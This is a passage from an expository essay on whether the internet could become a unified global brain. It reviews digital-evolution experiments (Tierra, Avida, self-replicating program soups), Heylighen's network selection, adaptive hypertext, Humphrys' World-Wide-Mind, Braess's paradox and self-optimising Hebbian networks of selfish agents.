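Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, attributed much of Tierra's failure to evolve complex programs to its simple environment. On a single machine, a complex program cannot beat a copier of twenty to sixty bytes, because it takes longer to copy and gains nothing in return. Ray proposed spreading Tierra over thousands of internet machines whose owners would donate spare processor time. Tierra would run only when a machine's user left it idle, so the available processor time would vary by place and hour. A program that could detect idle machines and move to them would leave more copies. Ray imagined programs migrating around the planet each day to stay on its night side.

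He hoped for a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animals more than 500 million years ago. He even imagined a single digital organism spread across the network, with distant parts sending information to a "central nervous system". This resembles a global brain, except that the brain would have belonged to one of many organisms competing on the internet.

The version Ray built began with a program of ten threads. A thread is one line of execution, so a program with several threads can do several things at once. In *Digital-Organic Analogies*, each thread is a "cell", and cells that execute the same part of the program form a "tissue". Two cells copied the program. The other eight each collected data from a different machine, then compared their findings to choose where to send the offspring. All ten ran from one shared copy of the program, so a cell could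 not multiply at the expense of the others. This is an especially strict form of what Heylighen and Campbell call "shared control".

Selection could change the program's code, and with it the number of cells and what each cell did. Thearling and Ray (1994), in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, had already found that selection could increase the number of threads working in parallel. Ray defined success in the network experiment as the evolution of a third type of cell.

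In some runs, a fault stopped the sensory system from working, which provided a useful control. The programs in these runs lost their sensory cells because sensing no longer helped them reproduce, so selection did not preserve it. *Non-functional Sensory System* describes a typical descendant with only one type of cell, which used 125 of the 4,352 bytes in its genome. In runs where the sensors worked, the sensory tissue split into two tissues that each took over part of the original job, raising the number of cell types from two to three. Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, also report that the programs evolved various ways to find processor time.

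This was progress by Ray's own measure, but far short of a Cambrian explosion. He had designed the sensing and choosing himself, and evolution only reorganised them. Ray conceded that digital evolution had "a very limited record of accomplishments". In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, he gives two possible reasons, both of which fit his results. The experiments may have been too small and too short, or software may be a poorer medium for evolution than chemistry.

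### Avida

*Digital Evolution* quotes Christoph Adami, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, calling Tierra "a proof of concept". He wanted a system he could use for controlled experiments, as the biologist Richard Lenski uses bacteria. In 1993 Adami created Avida with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown. As in Tierra, its programs copy themselves one instruction at a time and compete for memory and processor time. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains that a copying error replaces the right instruction with a randomly chosen one.

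Avida adds a reward that the experimenter controls. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, a program that performs a chosen task, such as adding two numbers, receives extra processor time and therefore copies itself faster. Researchers can thus select for a skill that has nothing to do with copying.

In 2003 Lenski and colleagues used this feature to study how a complex ability evolves. According to *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, they asked whether selection for intermediate steps matters in the evolution of a difficult logic function called EQU, short for "equals". EQU compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Some populations earned extra processor time for simpler logic functions as well as for EQU, while others earned it only for EQU. EQU evolved repeatedly in the populations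 rewarded for simpler functions and did not evolve in the others.

The logic explains why. Two bits are equal when both are 1 or when neither is. A program that can already test for "both" and for "neither" has most of what it needs to test for equality, and one or two further changes may complete the function. But those parts will persist only if they bring some benefit before the function is complete. The lone network of the previous section also depended on keeping its partial successes.

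This result is evidence against the idea that selection will find any useful organisation given enough time. Suppose that servers would catch fraudulent hotels if they all shared warnings and acted on them. A server gains nothing by sending warnings if no other server acts on them, or by looking for warnings if no other server sends them. Copying the most successful servers may never produce this arrangement unless each behaviour benefits a server on its own or somebody introduces both together.

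*A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior in Digital Organisms* describes Avida programs that evolved a way of counting their steps, although the researchers had not designed a task that needed a measure of distance. To count steps and use the result, a program has to store a number, update it as it moves and act on it, which is a rudimentary memory guiding behaviour. Both this ability and the ability to compute EQU belonged to individual programs. The population as a whole kept no count and made no joint decision about where to go.

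### Copying programs from random code

In both Tierra and Avida, a person wrote the first program that could copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that left this step out. The main one started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and one more, zero, could end a loop. In each round, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each joined string as one program and split it in half again. Instructions could change a byte or copy it elsewhere, so a program could rewrite itself and its partner. The system had no fitness function (a rule for scoring programs and choosing which to keep), and it never added or removed a program.

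Little seemed to happen for a long time. Then, in about 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that overwrote their partners with copies of themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses far better than a random one.

The researchers also tested whether takeovers happened because working copiers were present from the beginning. If they usually had been, takeovers should have come early, but only three of 1,000 runs of 128 rounds had a takeover. When the researchers planted one hand-written copier, 22% of runs did. Takeovers also occurred in about half of the runs that had no random mutation. The researchers concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs changed themselves and each other.

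Copiers arose much more easily in some programming languages than in others. One version of the language Forth allowed a copier one byte long, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest copier the team could write took 60 bytes. They altered the language until 25 bytes were enough, but no copier appeared even after billions of executions. A particular string of 25 bytes turns up by chance about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. Many other strings might also work, which would make the real odds better, but a copier plainly has to be short to arise by chance.

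Competition began once copiers existed. In soups that imitated the Z80 microprocessor, early copiers spread and settled into small communities of coexisting variants. Programs that copied blocks of memory more robustly usually replaced them later. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe several waves in which a more capable copier or group of copiers took over.

Members of the same Google team have since revised the account of how copiers first appear. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test in *BFF* that detects copiers directly, without waiting for them to take over. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are preserved through five successive copyings in repeated trials. The researchers then compared the soup with processes that generated programs at random.

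| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes in the proportions the soup wrote shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

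Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way of finding copiers. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza had earlier found self-copying programs in the language Lisp by random search, which fits this conclusion. But uniformly random bytes took about six times as many programs as the soup, so the table doesn't show that blind chance does as well. The last two mixtures reflect what the researchers already knew about copiers. For example, they added the value 64 because it helps a program write to the matching position in its partner.

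A copier still has to interact with other programs to spread, and random generation prevents this by treating every program separately. In another experiment, the team blocked copying steps that combined too many previously separate pieces of code. Copiers still appeared, but they did not take over the soup.

These findings help both sides of the dispute. People who expect a global brain can point out that selection doesn't have to be installed from outside, and needs only a medium in which programs can copy code and a copier short enough to arise. Sceptics can reply that the soup became highly ordered only when copying took hold, and that the SUBLEQ soups, which never produced a copier, stayed almost completely random. The experiments are therefore poor evidence for complex order without selection. Selection, broadly defined, may have begun even before the first full copier. Once it had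 begun, it favoured programs that were good at copying, whatever their effect on the soup.

On the internet, computers normally stop one program from overwriting another. Software spreads mostly through people, who install what they find useful, or through malicious programs. In Salon, George Dyson compares successful network code, which runs in millions of places at once, to a genotype at work in each of an organism's cells. The comparison fits the way code is copied, but the machines that run the code don't form a body that reproduces.

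### Was reproduction enough, and is it needed?

Reproduction did not produce unified cognition in any of these systems. The closest examples were individual programs, such as the step-counters in Avida and the ten-celled programs in Network Tierra that compared eight machines before choosing one. Sceptics would expect this, because those programs were the units that reproduced. The populations did improve with experience in one sense, since resistance to parasites spread through Tierra when it helped. But traits spread when they helped programs leave more copies of themselves. Tierra had no way to resolve the conflict between cooperators and cheaters for the good of the community, and none of the populations pooled what their members detected to make a common choice.

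Reproduction may still be necessary for unified cognition, even though it was not enough in these experiments. Other things may be needed too, such as a richer environment, more time or rewards for the intermediate steps. The experiments also copied programs inside a world but never copied the worlds themselves, so they did not include the selection among whole systems that sceptics have in mind.

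A more direct test would start with a hundred small networks of servers and score each network as a whole, for instance on how often it protects travellers from fraud. The experimenters would copy the best networks with small changes, then repeat the scoring and copying for many generations. They would also run one network of the same size that could adjust its own connections but did not compete or reproduce. Unified cognition in the copied networks would show that selection among whole networks can produce it, but only unified cognition in the single network would show that such selection is unnecessary.

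## How servers that improve their services could form one system

The internet does not copy itself as the programs in Tierra and Avida do, so anyone who expects it to become one system has to explain how a single network could become better organised. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) starts by arguing that life does not depend on reproduction, since a childless aunt is alive and computer viruses, which copy themselves, are not. He defines a living system by autopoiesis, which means that it keeps producing its own components, as a cell keeps rebuilding its molecules. Human society produces its own people, roads and machines, so Heylighen counts it as living even though there is only one global society.

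This definition explains little about cognition, since a plant also maintains itself. He still needs a process, which he calls "network selection" or "bootstrapping", that improves the organisation.

### Network selection step by step

Network selection begins with specialisation. Heylighen cites a computer simulation by Brian Gaines in which individuals who supplied a service successfully, even by accident, received more requests for it, which made them more expert. In the travel example, a server that handles card payments well gets more of them, and its operator can afford to improve it.

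Specialists then depend on each other, because the payment server has no timetables and the timetable server can't charge a card. Each component turns what others produce into something else and passes that on in return for payment, which it spends on its own supplies.

Because clients pay for what they receive, they can drop a poor supplier. If several components do the same job, those that suit their clients best survive. Heylighen thinks that even a monopoly, such as a government agency, comes under pressure to improve. A component tends to keep changes that make it more productive and to try something else when a change makes it less productive.

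Each improvement also changes conditions for neighbouring servers. If the payment server halves its response time, the hotel-price server may become the slowest part of a booking, and the travel site will start searching for a faster one. Heylighen concludes that the components keep adapting to each other, which makes the whole network more efficient and coherent "without need for external selection".

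Heylighen keeps selection among the network's components. Suppliers vary, clients choose between them, and some suppliers disappear. He drops only selection of the network as a whole. His account is therefore consistent with the claim that improvement requires selection, so sceptics have to show that selection by clients fails to improve the whole network.

Heylighen's main example is a client that bypasses a chain of suppliers. Suppose component i supplies j, j supplies k, and k supplies l. If component h can turn i's output directly into what l needs, l can switch from k to h, and the chain i → j → k → l becomes i → h → l. Heylighen imagines a company that needs a constant supply of news and gets it through three organisations, which separately collect the news, print it and deliver the paper. When a single organisation offers to send the same news by computer, more quickly and cheaply,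 the company cancels its old contract. This shortens the route from event to reader, although the company was only trying to get its news sooner.

The network can also gain components. For example, winemaking leaves huge quantities of grape seeds, from which a new business can extract substances for medicines. That business then needs solvents and equipment, which creates an opportunity for other suppliers. Heylighen expects such opportunities to multiply, making the network both more varied and more tightly connected.

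### What network selection leaves out

Network selection depends on cooperation that it does not produce. Heylighen says that a division of labour can develop only where people already cooperate. He suggests that markets were slow to bring growth to the former Soviet states because the people trading there lacked enforceable contracts and fair play. He prefers to explain human cooperation by conformity to shared norms, helped by selection between groups with different norms. His account therefore still includes selection between groups, but at an earlier stage. The internet can build on this cooperation because its operators already have contracts, courts and technical standards. Software agents that dealt only with each other would need another source of cooperation.

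Clients are also poor judges of harm to other people. As Heylighen says, a buyer doesn't care how a supplier makes something, as long as the quantity and quality are satisfactory. Suppose one payment server spends two seconds checking every hotel for fraud, and a rival skips the check. A travel site that loses nothing when a hotel cheats its customers will switch to the faster rival. Network selection then makes bookings faster by removing the network's protection against fraud.

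Heylighen acknowledges that markets produce speculative bubbles and ignore pollution. He says that replacing individual producers or consumers can't correct these faults, and that only an outside system can, such as a government that imposes regulations, taxes or subsidies on everyone. He adds that nobody can replace the global market, though voters can replace an unsuccessful government. This is close to Stewart's argument for managers. It is also a large concession, because if correcting the market takes a government, then mutual adjustment among suppliers is not enough to make the whole system work well.

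Of the four tests for unified cognition, network selection clearly passes only the one about replacing parts. Clients care about what a supplier does, so the arrangement can survive when individual suppliers are replaced. It does moderately well at sharing information and at learning. Buyers can learn of a shortage from a price rise without knowing its cause, and the network rearranges itself when a supplier fails. But prices leave out most of the information the parts hold, including which glowing hotel reviews are false. Network selection does not settle conflicts in favour of common goals unless something else corrects the faults Heylighen lists.

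### A web that learns from its readers

Heylighen thought the internet of 2007 already performed some functions of a nervous system, such as carrying signals and storing memories. It did not yet learn new associations by itself, but he and Johan Bollen had tried to show how it could. In their view, the web "evolves, but does not adapt", because authors keep adding pages and links but no mechanism corrects the bad ones. Their paper *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (1996) describes a small web that adjusted its links according to how people used them.

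It had 150 pages, one for each of the 150 most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts. Each page listed the other nouns in order of the strength of the link to them, with the ten strongest in view. The links started with small random strengths, so the first visitors to "mind" found "table" and "order" at the top of the list. Volunteers from all over the internet chose the word that they associated most strongly with the title, moved to that word's page and chose again. Three rules changed the strengths as they went:

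- **Frequency:** when a reader moves from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- **Transitivity:** when a reader moves from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- **Symmetry:** when a reader moves from A to B, the link from B back to A gains 0.3.

When a reader goes from "mind" to "thought" and then to "language", the two links the reader followed gain 1 each, the two reverse links gain 0.3 each, and the shortcut from "mind" to "language" gains 0.5. Since every link started below 0.1, one such reader could put "language" among the top ten words for "mind" early in the experiment, although the reader never chose it there. Later readers would strengthen the shortcut by using it, but other links would overtake it if readers ignored it.

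According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment*, Bollen and Heylighen ran the experiment twice in 1995 and used the symmetry rule only the second time. They estimated that over 600 people took part in each run. As they explain in *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, they based this estimate on the number of page requests and assumed that most people took part only once. The average visitor made about ten choices.

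Both networks were fairly well organised after only 2,500 choices, or one for every nine possible links. The strongest links from "mind" changed as follows:

| Rank | At the start | After 600 choices | After 4,200 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | table | thought | thought |
| 2 | order | idea | idea |
| 3 | figure | research | knowledge |
| 4 | party | problem | view |
| 5 | question | need | education |

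The table's headings give the number of choices made across the whole network, so only a few of the first 600 can have been made on the page for "mind".

The rules dealt only with single links, but the words also formed groups. In the second run, the researchers found nine clusters, including one for time, with words such as "century", "evening" and "week". The clusters from the two runs overlapped by 76%, although the runs had different readers and random starting strengths. Bollen and Heylighen caution that two runs are too few to prove that such a network always settles into much the same structure.

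The network also failed in one way, which Bollen and Heylighen call the "attractor effect". Words with many incoming links drew more readers, whose visits created more direct links to those words. In the first run, almost every path ended in the same cluster, and words outside it had few visits from which the network could learn. The problem was milder in the second run. Bollen and Heylighen credit the symmetry rule for this, because it created links leading back out of popular clusters. The researchers added that rule themselves, and the network had no way to detect that part of it was learning too little.

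The experiment is good evidence that one network can acquire useful structure from many local choices without competing against other networks. But the readers already knew which words belong together, so the network recorded existing knowledge rather than discovering any. The process also involved some selection. Bollen and Heylighen describe the transitivity and symmetry rules as producing variation and the frequency rule as selecting among the results, though links do not reproduce.

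A trained network of this kind can also answer questions. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Finding words through spreading activation* explains that each word in a query receives some activation, which spreads along its links in proportion to their strength. If several words link to the same word, the activation it receives from them is added together. Suppose a query contains "building", "work" and "paper", which link to "office" with strengths of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. "Office" then receives 0.9. If only "building" links to "house", with a strength of 0.6, "house" receives 0.6. The network therefore answers "office", although it would have answered "house" if the query had contained only "building". These strengths are invented, but Heylighen reports that the prototype did produce "office" from these three words.

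This comes close to passing the test of sharing information, because it combines choices that many people made on separate pages. The network also kept its organisation while its readers came and went. Its learning is less impressive, since a click records only what a reader picked, not whether the choice turned out well. That hardly mattered in the noun experiment, because the researchers wanted to capture readers' associations. On a web of real hotels, a page with a misleading title would grow stronger every time the title misled someone into clicking. If two pages conflicted, the more popular one would prevail.

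Heylighen proposed further tools for making decisions. One was PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine, which rates a page highly if other highly rated pages link to it. Another was a shopping agent that would compare prices and place the order. He acknowledged that choosing a good sequence of actions was the hardest function to build into the network.

### Minds assembled from remote servers

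In *Distributing a Mind on the Internet*, the computer scientist Mark Humphrys (2001) called claims that the network itself might be intelligent "at best vague and unconvincing analogies" with the brain. He argued that a network mind needs a network of AI programs, whereas the web has only pages and links. He proposed the World-Wide-Mind, in which people could combine programs that different laboratories had written and kept on their own machines.

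The system has three main kinds of server. A world server runs a robot or a simulated world, reports its current state and carries out actions in it. A mind server receives that state and suggests an action. An action selection server consults several mind servers and picks one of their suggestions. A user's program passes the state of the world to the action selection server, passes the chosen action back to the world server, and repeats the cycle. Like a mind server, an action selection server takes in a state and returns an action, so it can serve as one of the mind servers in a larger combination.

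The mind servers may come from authors who have never met and use incompatible methods, so Humphrys has them communicate through numbers. A mind server's Q-value for an action measures how good that action is for the server's own goal. Its W-value measures how much it would lose if another server won. In one version, this is the Q-value of the action it prefers minus the Q-value of the action that would happen instead. Suppose one server looks after a robot's battery and another builds a map of its surroundings:

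| | Q-value of charging | Q-value of exploring | W-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery server | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Mapping server | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Selecting the action with the highest Q-value makes the robot explore, and it may run out of power, whereas selecting the one with the highest W-value makes it charge, at a loss of only 2 for the mapping server. The action selection server can reach this compromise without any knowledge of batteries or maps.

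The weak point is that servers can exaggerate their weights. Whoever wrote the mapping server could multiply all its weights by a hundred and win every contest. Humphrys describes the weights as what a server is willing to "pay", and one of the schemes he lists has the action selection server redistribute payments. A server with a limited budget would use it up faster by exaggerating. But then somebody has to issue the currency and prevent cheating, which brings back the problem of who pays for enforcement.

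The scheme also lets users improve combinations of servers. Users try different sets of servers in the same world and publish those that work. Other users can take a published combination and override one server in the situations it handles badly. This produces many whole systems. People copy the successful ones with changes, and the copies compete on overall performance. Sceptics might welcome this process because it resembles the selection among whole networks that the internet lacks, although human judgement takes the place of survival.

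Humphrys has the clearest answer to the problem of conflict, because every combination of servers includes one dedicated to resolving it. He also planned for missing parts, treating a broken link as a kind of brain damage that a well-designed mind should survive. His proposal does less well on the other two tests. Individual mind servers can learn, but the combination learns only if its action selection server does, or if users keep trying new arrangements. And because the mind servers share only numbers, most of the information in each one never reaches the others. These conclusions apply to a single combination controlling a single body, and the internet could contain thousands of such minds without becoming a mind itself.

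### Shorter paths and designed values

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, expected intelligent machines to draw the whole network together. His argument concerns its diameter, which he defines as the average length of the shortest path between two members. For a network of N members with k links each, he estimates that the diameter is at least about

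log N / log k

You can reach k members in one step, about k² in two, and about k^d in d steps. The diameter is roughly the value of d at which k^d equals N. Hibbard cites an estimate that a person can know only about 200 others well. For ten billion people with 200 links each, the formula gives 10 / 2.3, or about 4.3 steps. The real figure would be higher, because your friends tend to know each other and their links often lead back to people you have already reached. Hibbard mentions the popular figure of six.

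Hibbard reports that the network of neurons in a brain has a smaller diameter, about 2.6 in mammals from mice to whales. It stays about the same because neurons in larger brains have more connections. Short paths matter for learning, he says, because a neuron needs to receive feedback while the stimulus is still present. By his formula, ten billion people would each need about 7,000 close links to match a diameter of 2.6. People can't maintain that many, so Hibbard concluded that the largest members of a global brain would have to be machines. If one intelligent server knew practically everybody, almost any two people would be two steps apart through it.

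Short paths are useful for sharing information, but a false review reaches everybody in two steps just as easily as a fraud warning. Heylighen makes a similar point about what he calls reduced friction. When goods and messages move more easily, so do infectious diseases and computer viruses, and a small disturbance can set off a longer chain of effects. He thinks this creates pressure to develop better controls, but that doesn't guarantee anyone will develop them in time.

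A hub of this size would also have great power over everyone who relied on it. Hibbard expected the market for such servers to tend towards monopoly. He warned that companies and governments would have motives to build machines with selfish values, and he wanted public education to help prevent this. He thought that because people can design a machine's values, they could build machines that promote human happiness instead of accepting whatever evolution produces. A well-designed hub could learn from results and settle conflicts for the common good. But Hibbard doesn't explain how to build one, and the whole system would depend on a single part that would be hard to replace.

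In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay apparently from the late 1990s, Goertzel also doubted that just any collection of good programs would form a web mind. He thought this no more likely than randomly wired pieces of brain tissue forming a working cortex. He wrote that an intelligent system needs "not only clever parts, but also clever organization". He expected the web to become intelligent within a few decades, but wanted people to guide its early development with software built for that purpose.

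Goertzel's design, WebMind, would turn web pages into active programs. Each page would keep the links that people had made and gain others that the system created when it detected related content. A new page would move around the network until it found a suitable place, and activation would then spread from it to related pages. The finished network would link related pages, as memory links related ideas, and would also form a hierarchy in which simple patterns combine into more abstract ones and the higher levels influence the lower. Goertzel took both structures from the "psynet" model, his general theory of mind.

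In WebMind's design, links between related pages would spread information, the network would learn by reorganising these links, and their pattern could survive the loss of individual pages. It's less clear how the system would settle a dispute between pages that serve different owners. Goertzel admitted that nobody had definitively demonstrated the psynet model. He says WebMind proves that a truly intelligent web system is possible, but he judges intelligence by that model's criteria, so the proof will convince only those who already accept the model. He promises a prototype for 1997 but gives no results in the essay.

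### When every request takes its best route

Heylighen's argument depends on the whole system improving when its parts make better choices. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a case in which the whole does not improve. His example was about road traffic, but it applies equally well to servers.

Suppose 4,000 requests travel from a group of travel sites to a booking system. They can go through server A and then along a slow line, or along another slow line and then through server B. Each slow line takes 45 units of time, however many requests use it. Each server takes 1 unit for every 100 requests it handles. The requests divide evenly, because if one route were more crowded, some requests would be faster on the other. Each server then handles 2,000 requests, and every request takes 20 + 45 = 65 units.

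Now somebody adds an instant link from A to B. A request can go through both servers and avoid both slow lines. The first request on this route takes 20 + 20 = 40 units, so others switch to it. The table shows what happens as more requests switch, with the rest still split evenly between the old routes.

| Requests using the new link | Delay on the old routes | Delay on the new route | Average delay |
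|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 40 | 65 |
| 500 | 67.5 | 45 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 75 | 60 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 80 | 70 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 85 | 80 | 80 |

At every stage the new route is faster than the old ones, so requests keep switching until all 4,000 pass through both servers. Each then takes 40 + 40 = 80 units, 15 more than before the link existed. A request that returned to an old route would take even longer, 40 + 45 = 85 units.

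Each request that switches saves time but uses two crowded servers instead of one, which slows the other requests. In Heylighen's bypass, component l similarly replaces a long chain with a short one because the short one is better for l, without accounting for the clients that already depend on h. If h becomes crowded, Heylighen would expect its clients to leave. In Braess's network, they stay because the old routes have become even worse. Hibbard's measure would not reveal the problem either, since the new link shortens the path between A and B and doesn't lengthen any others.

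Despite the paradox, mutual adjustment can work. With only 2,000 requests, the same link would cut everyone's delay from 55 units to 40. At 3,000 requests it would make no difference, and above that, in this example, it would increase the delay. A link that once helped can therefore start to slow everyone down as the network grows. An operator who checks only one server will find nothing wrong, because each server still works as it did before.

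Fees could remedy this without a central controller. Suppose each server charges every request a fee equal to the server's current delay, and each request takes the route with the lowest total of delay and fees, counting one unit of fee as one unit of time. In this example, the fee equals the extra delay that one more request causes the others at that server. Traffic then settles with 500 requests on the new link and 2,250 at each server, where the delay and the fee are both 22.5. Delay plus fees comes to 22.5 + 22.5 + 45 = 90 on an old route and 4 × 22.5 = 90 on the new one, so no request gains by switching. The average delay, excluding fees, is 64.7, slightly better than before the link existed.

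This is probably the best reply to Heylighen, because each server can calculate the fee from its own traffic. But a server that sets prices in its own interest has no particular reason to charge that amount. It might charge more to earn more, or less to take business from a rival. Somebody has to impose the rule, or the network has to find it. A single network could do that by trial and error if it measured the total delay with different fees, or with the link open and closed, and kept the setting with the least delay. It would need a measure of its overall performance and some way for that measure to change how its parts behave, but it would not need rival networks.

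## How a network can learn as a whole without being selected

Finding the right fee by trial and error requires somebody to measure the delay across the whole network. *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* (Watson, Mills and Buckley, 2011) describes a network that improves its overall result although nothing in it measures that result. Each agent acts in its own interest, and the network is not copied and does not compete with other networks. This model is the strongest formal support for the view that a system can become better organised without selection among systems.

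### How the model works

Each agent is in one of two states, +1 or −1, which could stand for two data formats or any other choice between two options. An agent's payoff depends on its connections to the others:

uᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × sᵢ × sⱼ

Here uᵢ is the payoff of agent i, sᵢ is its state, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to agent j. The sum runs over all the other agents. A positive weight rewards two agents for being in the same state, and a negative weight rewards them for being in different states. A weight of zero means they have no connection.

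An agent switches state whenever this raises its own payoff. Eventually the network settles into a state where no agent can gain by switching alone. Many of these states are poor compromises. Suppose agent A does best by matching both B and C, while B and C do best by differing from each other. Whatever the three do, at least one connection goes unsatisfied. A large network contains so many such conflicts that finding the best compromise is hard even for a computer.

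Two further processes make the network learn. From time to time a disturbance sets every agent to a random state, and the network settles again. Meanwhile, each agent slowly changes the weights of its connections in whichever direction raises its present payoff. If agents i and j are in the same state, sᵢ × sⱼ is 1, so a higher weight pays better. If they are in different states, the product is −1 and a lower weight pays better. In both cases the change is

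Δwᵢⱼ = r × sᵢ × sⱼ

where r is a small positive number called the learning rate. This is Hebb's rule, named after the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who suggested in 1949 that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when the cells are active together. Learning by this rule is called Hebbian learning. In brains, natural selection presumably produced cells that follow it. The agents in the model follow it because each change pays immediately.

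Each connection has a fixed original part and a learned part that the agents can alter. The agents respond to both parts together, but Watson and colleagues score every resting state by the original parts alone, so the agents cannot improve the result by making the problem easier.

### Five servers

The process can be followed by hand in a small network. Suppose servers A, B and C exchange data constantly, and so do D and E. Connections inside each group have a weight of 1, and the six between the groups have a weight of 0.1. Each server uses one of two data formats, and the network has two kinds of resting state.

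| | Payoff of A, B and C | Payoff of D and E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five use one format | 2.2 each | 1.3 each | 9.2 |
| Each group has its own format | 1.8 each | 0.7 each | 6.8 |

Every server would have a higher payoff if they all used a single format, but a network already split between formats stays that way. If D switched alone, its payoff would drop from 0.7 to −0.7, because it would lose its strong connection to E and gain only three weak ones.

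From a random start, with the servers acting in random order, the network reaches a single format in 17 of 24 cases, or about 71%. It reaches this better state more often because A, B and C often start divided two to one. Each server in that majority then has one partner that agrees with it and one that doesn't, so its weak connections to D and E determine what it does.

The weights can now change, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a maximum weight of 1, the cap that Watson and colleagues use. The connections inside the groups stay at 1. The six connections between the groups gain 0.01 whenever the network settles on one format and lose 0.01 whenever it splits. Gains are more frequent than losses, so these weights drift upwards and pass one third after an average of about 58 disturbances. D's payoff in a split network is then below zero, so D switches and E follows. The split is no longer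 a resting state, and the network reaches a single format from every start.

This would not work if the network learned too fast. With a learning rate of 0.5, one split would take the weights between the groups from 0.1 to −0.4. A single format would then no longer be a resting state, and the network would split every time. The network would therefore have a 29% chance of locking permanently into the worse arrangement the first time it settled.

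When D switches, its payoff by the original weights is still −0.7 until E joins it. D accepts this temporary loss because its learned connections to A, B and C now count for more. A server that considered only its original payoff would never have moved. The mechanism therefore requires operators who come to favour familiar partners, perhaps because they have invested in a link or don't reconsider it. Watson and colleagues mention a related model in which the agents are creatures of habit and act on a distorted view of their payoffs.

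### Finding states the network has never visited

In the five-server network, learning reinforced a state that the network already reached most of the time. In a larger network, learning can also favour a state that the network has never been in. Suppose that each of five groups has settled on a format internally, and that the network has come to rest five times, each time with a different group disagreeing with the other four. Any two groups have then agreed three times and disagreed twice, so every connection between groups has gained r three times and lost it twice, leaving it slightly stronger than before. Together, these connections favour a state in which all five groups agree.

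Watson and colleagues call this generalisation, and it is a familiar property of networks that store memories by Hebb's rule. A network can average out the errors in several similar states, as in this example. It can also combine a good solution to one part of a problem from one state with a good solution to another part from a second. Engineers who build memories from such networks regard combinations the network never visited as a nuisance, because a memory shouldn't recall things that never happened, but these combinations are an advantage when the network is used to find better arrangements.

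Generalisation helps only if the visited states are a good guide to the unvisited ones. The researchers argue that where many pairwise connections add up to the total, better resting states tend to be reached from more starting points. The network therefore visits them more often, learns more from them and then visits them more often still. The researchers say this tendency won't hold in every instance.

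The simulations covered two networks, with 100 independent runs of each. In the first, 100 agents formed 20 groups of five, with connection weights of 1 inside the groups and 0.01 between them. Each group could settle into either of two states, which gives the network 2²⁰ resting states, or just over a million. Only two of these, with all 100 agents in the same state, were the best possible. The network reached one of them 0.08% of the times it settled before learning, and 95.8% of the times after 150 disturbances with learning. On average, it had to settle 76 times to reach one for the first time, compared with 1,010 times when the connections stayed fixed. Recall can't explain that difference, because the network had no best state to recall until it first reached one.

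The second network had 120 agents with about eight connections each, and every connection was randomly 1 or −1, so no arrangement could satisfy them all. After 500 disturbances, the state the network reached most often was better than 99.56% of the states it had found before learning. This result is more impressive than the first network's because nobody had built a neat solution into the problem.

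Weber, Koch and Froese (2022), in *Scaling up the self-optimization model by means of on-the-fly computation of weights*, later found similar behaviour in a network of 10,000 agents. The largest network in the earlier studies they list had 400. Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025), in *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks*, warn that, depending on the learning rate and the initial weights, the network may come to always reach a state that is not the best one. They also say that the method cannot compete with the best specialised programs in speed or in guaranteeing the best answer.

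### Learning in a network of springs

A sceptic could still object that agents pursuing payoffs are not a neutral starting point, since selection or design normally produces such agents. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, removed the agents altogether. They simulated masses joined by springs that are slightly plastic, as all real springs are. If the network holds a spring with a natural length of 10 at a length of 12, its natural length slowly creeps towards 12 and the tension fades. The rule is

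rate of change of l = (k / γₘ) × (d − l)

where l is the spring's natural length, d is its present length, k is its stiffness, and γₘ measures how strongly it resists lasting change.

After a disturbance, the masses move quickly until the forces on them balance, usually with some springs still stretched and others compressed. These springs then slowly deform, which makes the network more likely to return to that arrangement. In a network of 15 masses, the springs deformed while the masses rested in one arbitrary arrangement. Afterwards, the network returned to that arrangement from more than 98% of random starts.

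That is only memory, so the researchers also tested for learning. They repeatedly disturbed a network of 300 masses in which springs joined about half of all pairs. They scored each arrangement the network settled into by the energy it would have had with the original springs, where lower energy means less unresolved tension. In eight of ten runs, the network ended more than three standard deviations below the average energy of the arrangements it had found before learning. If those energies follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale the researchers used, fewer than one in 700 arrangements would have an energy that low by chance.

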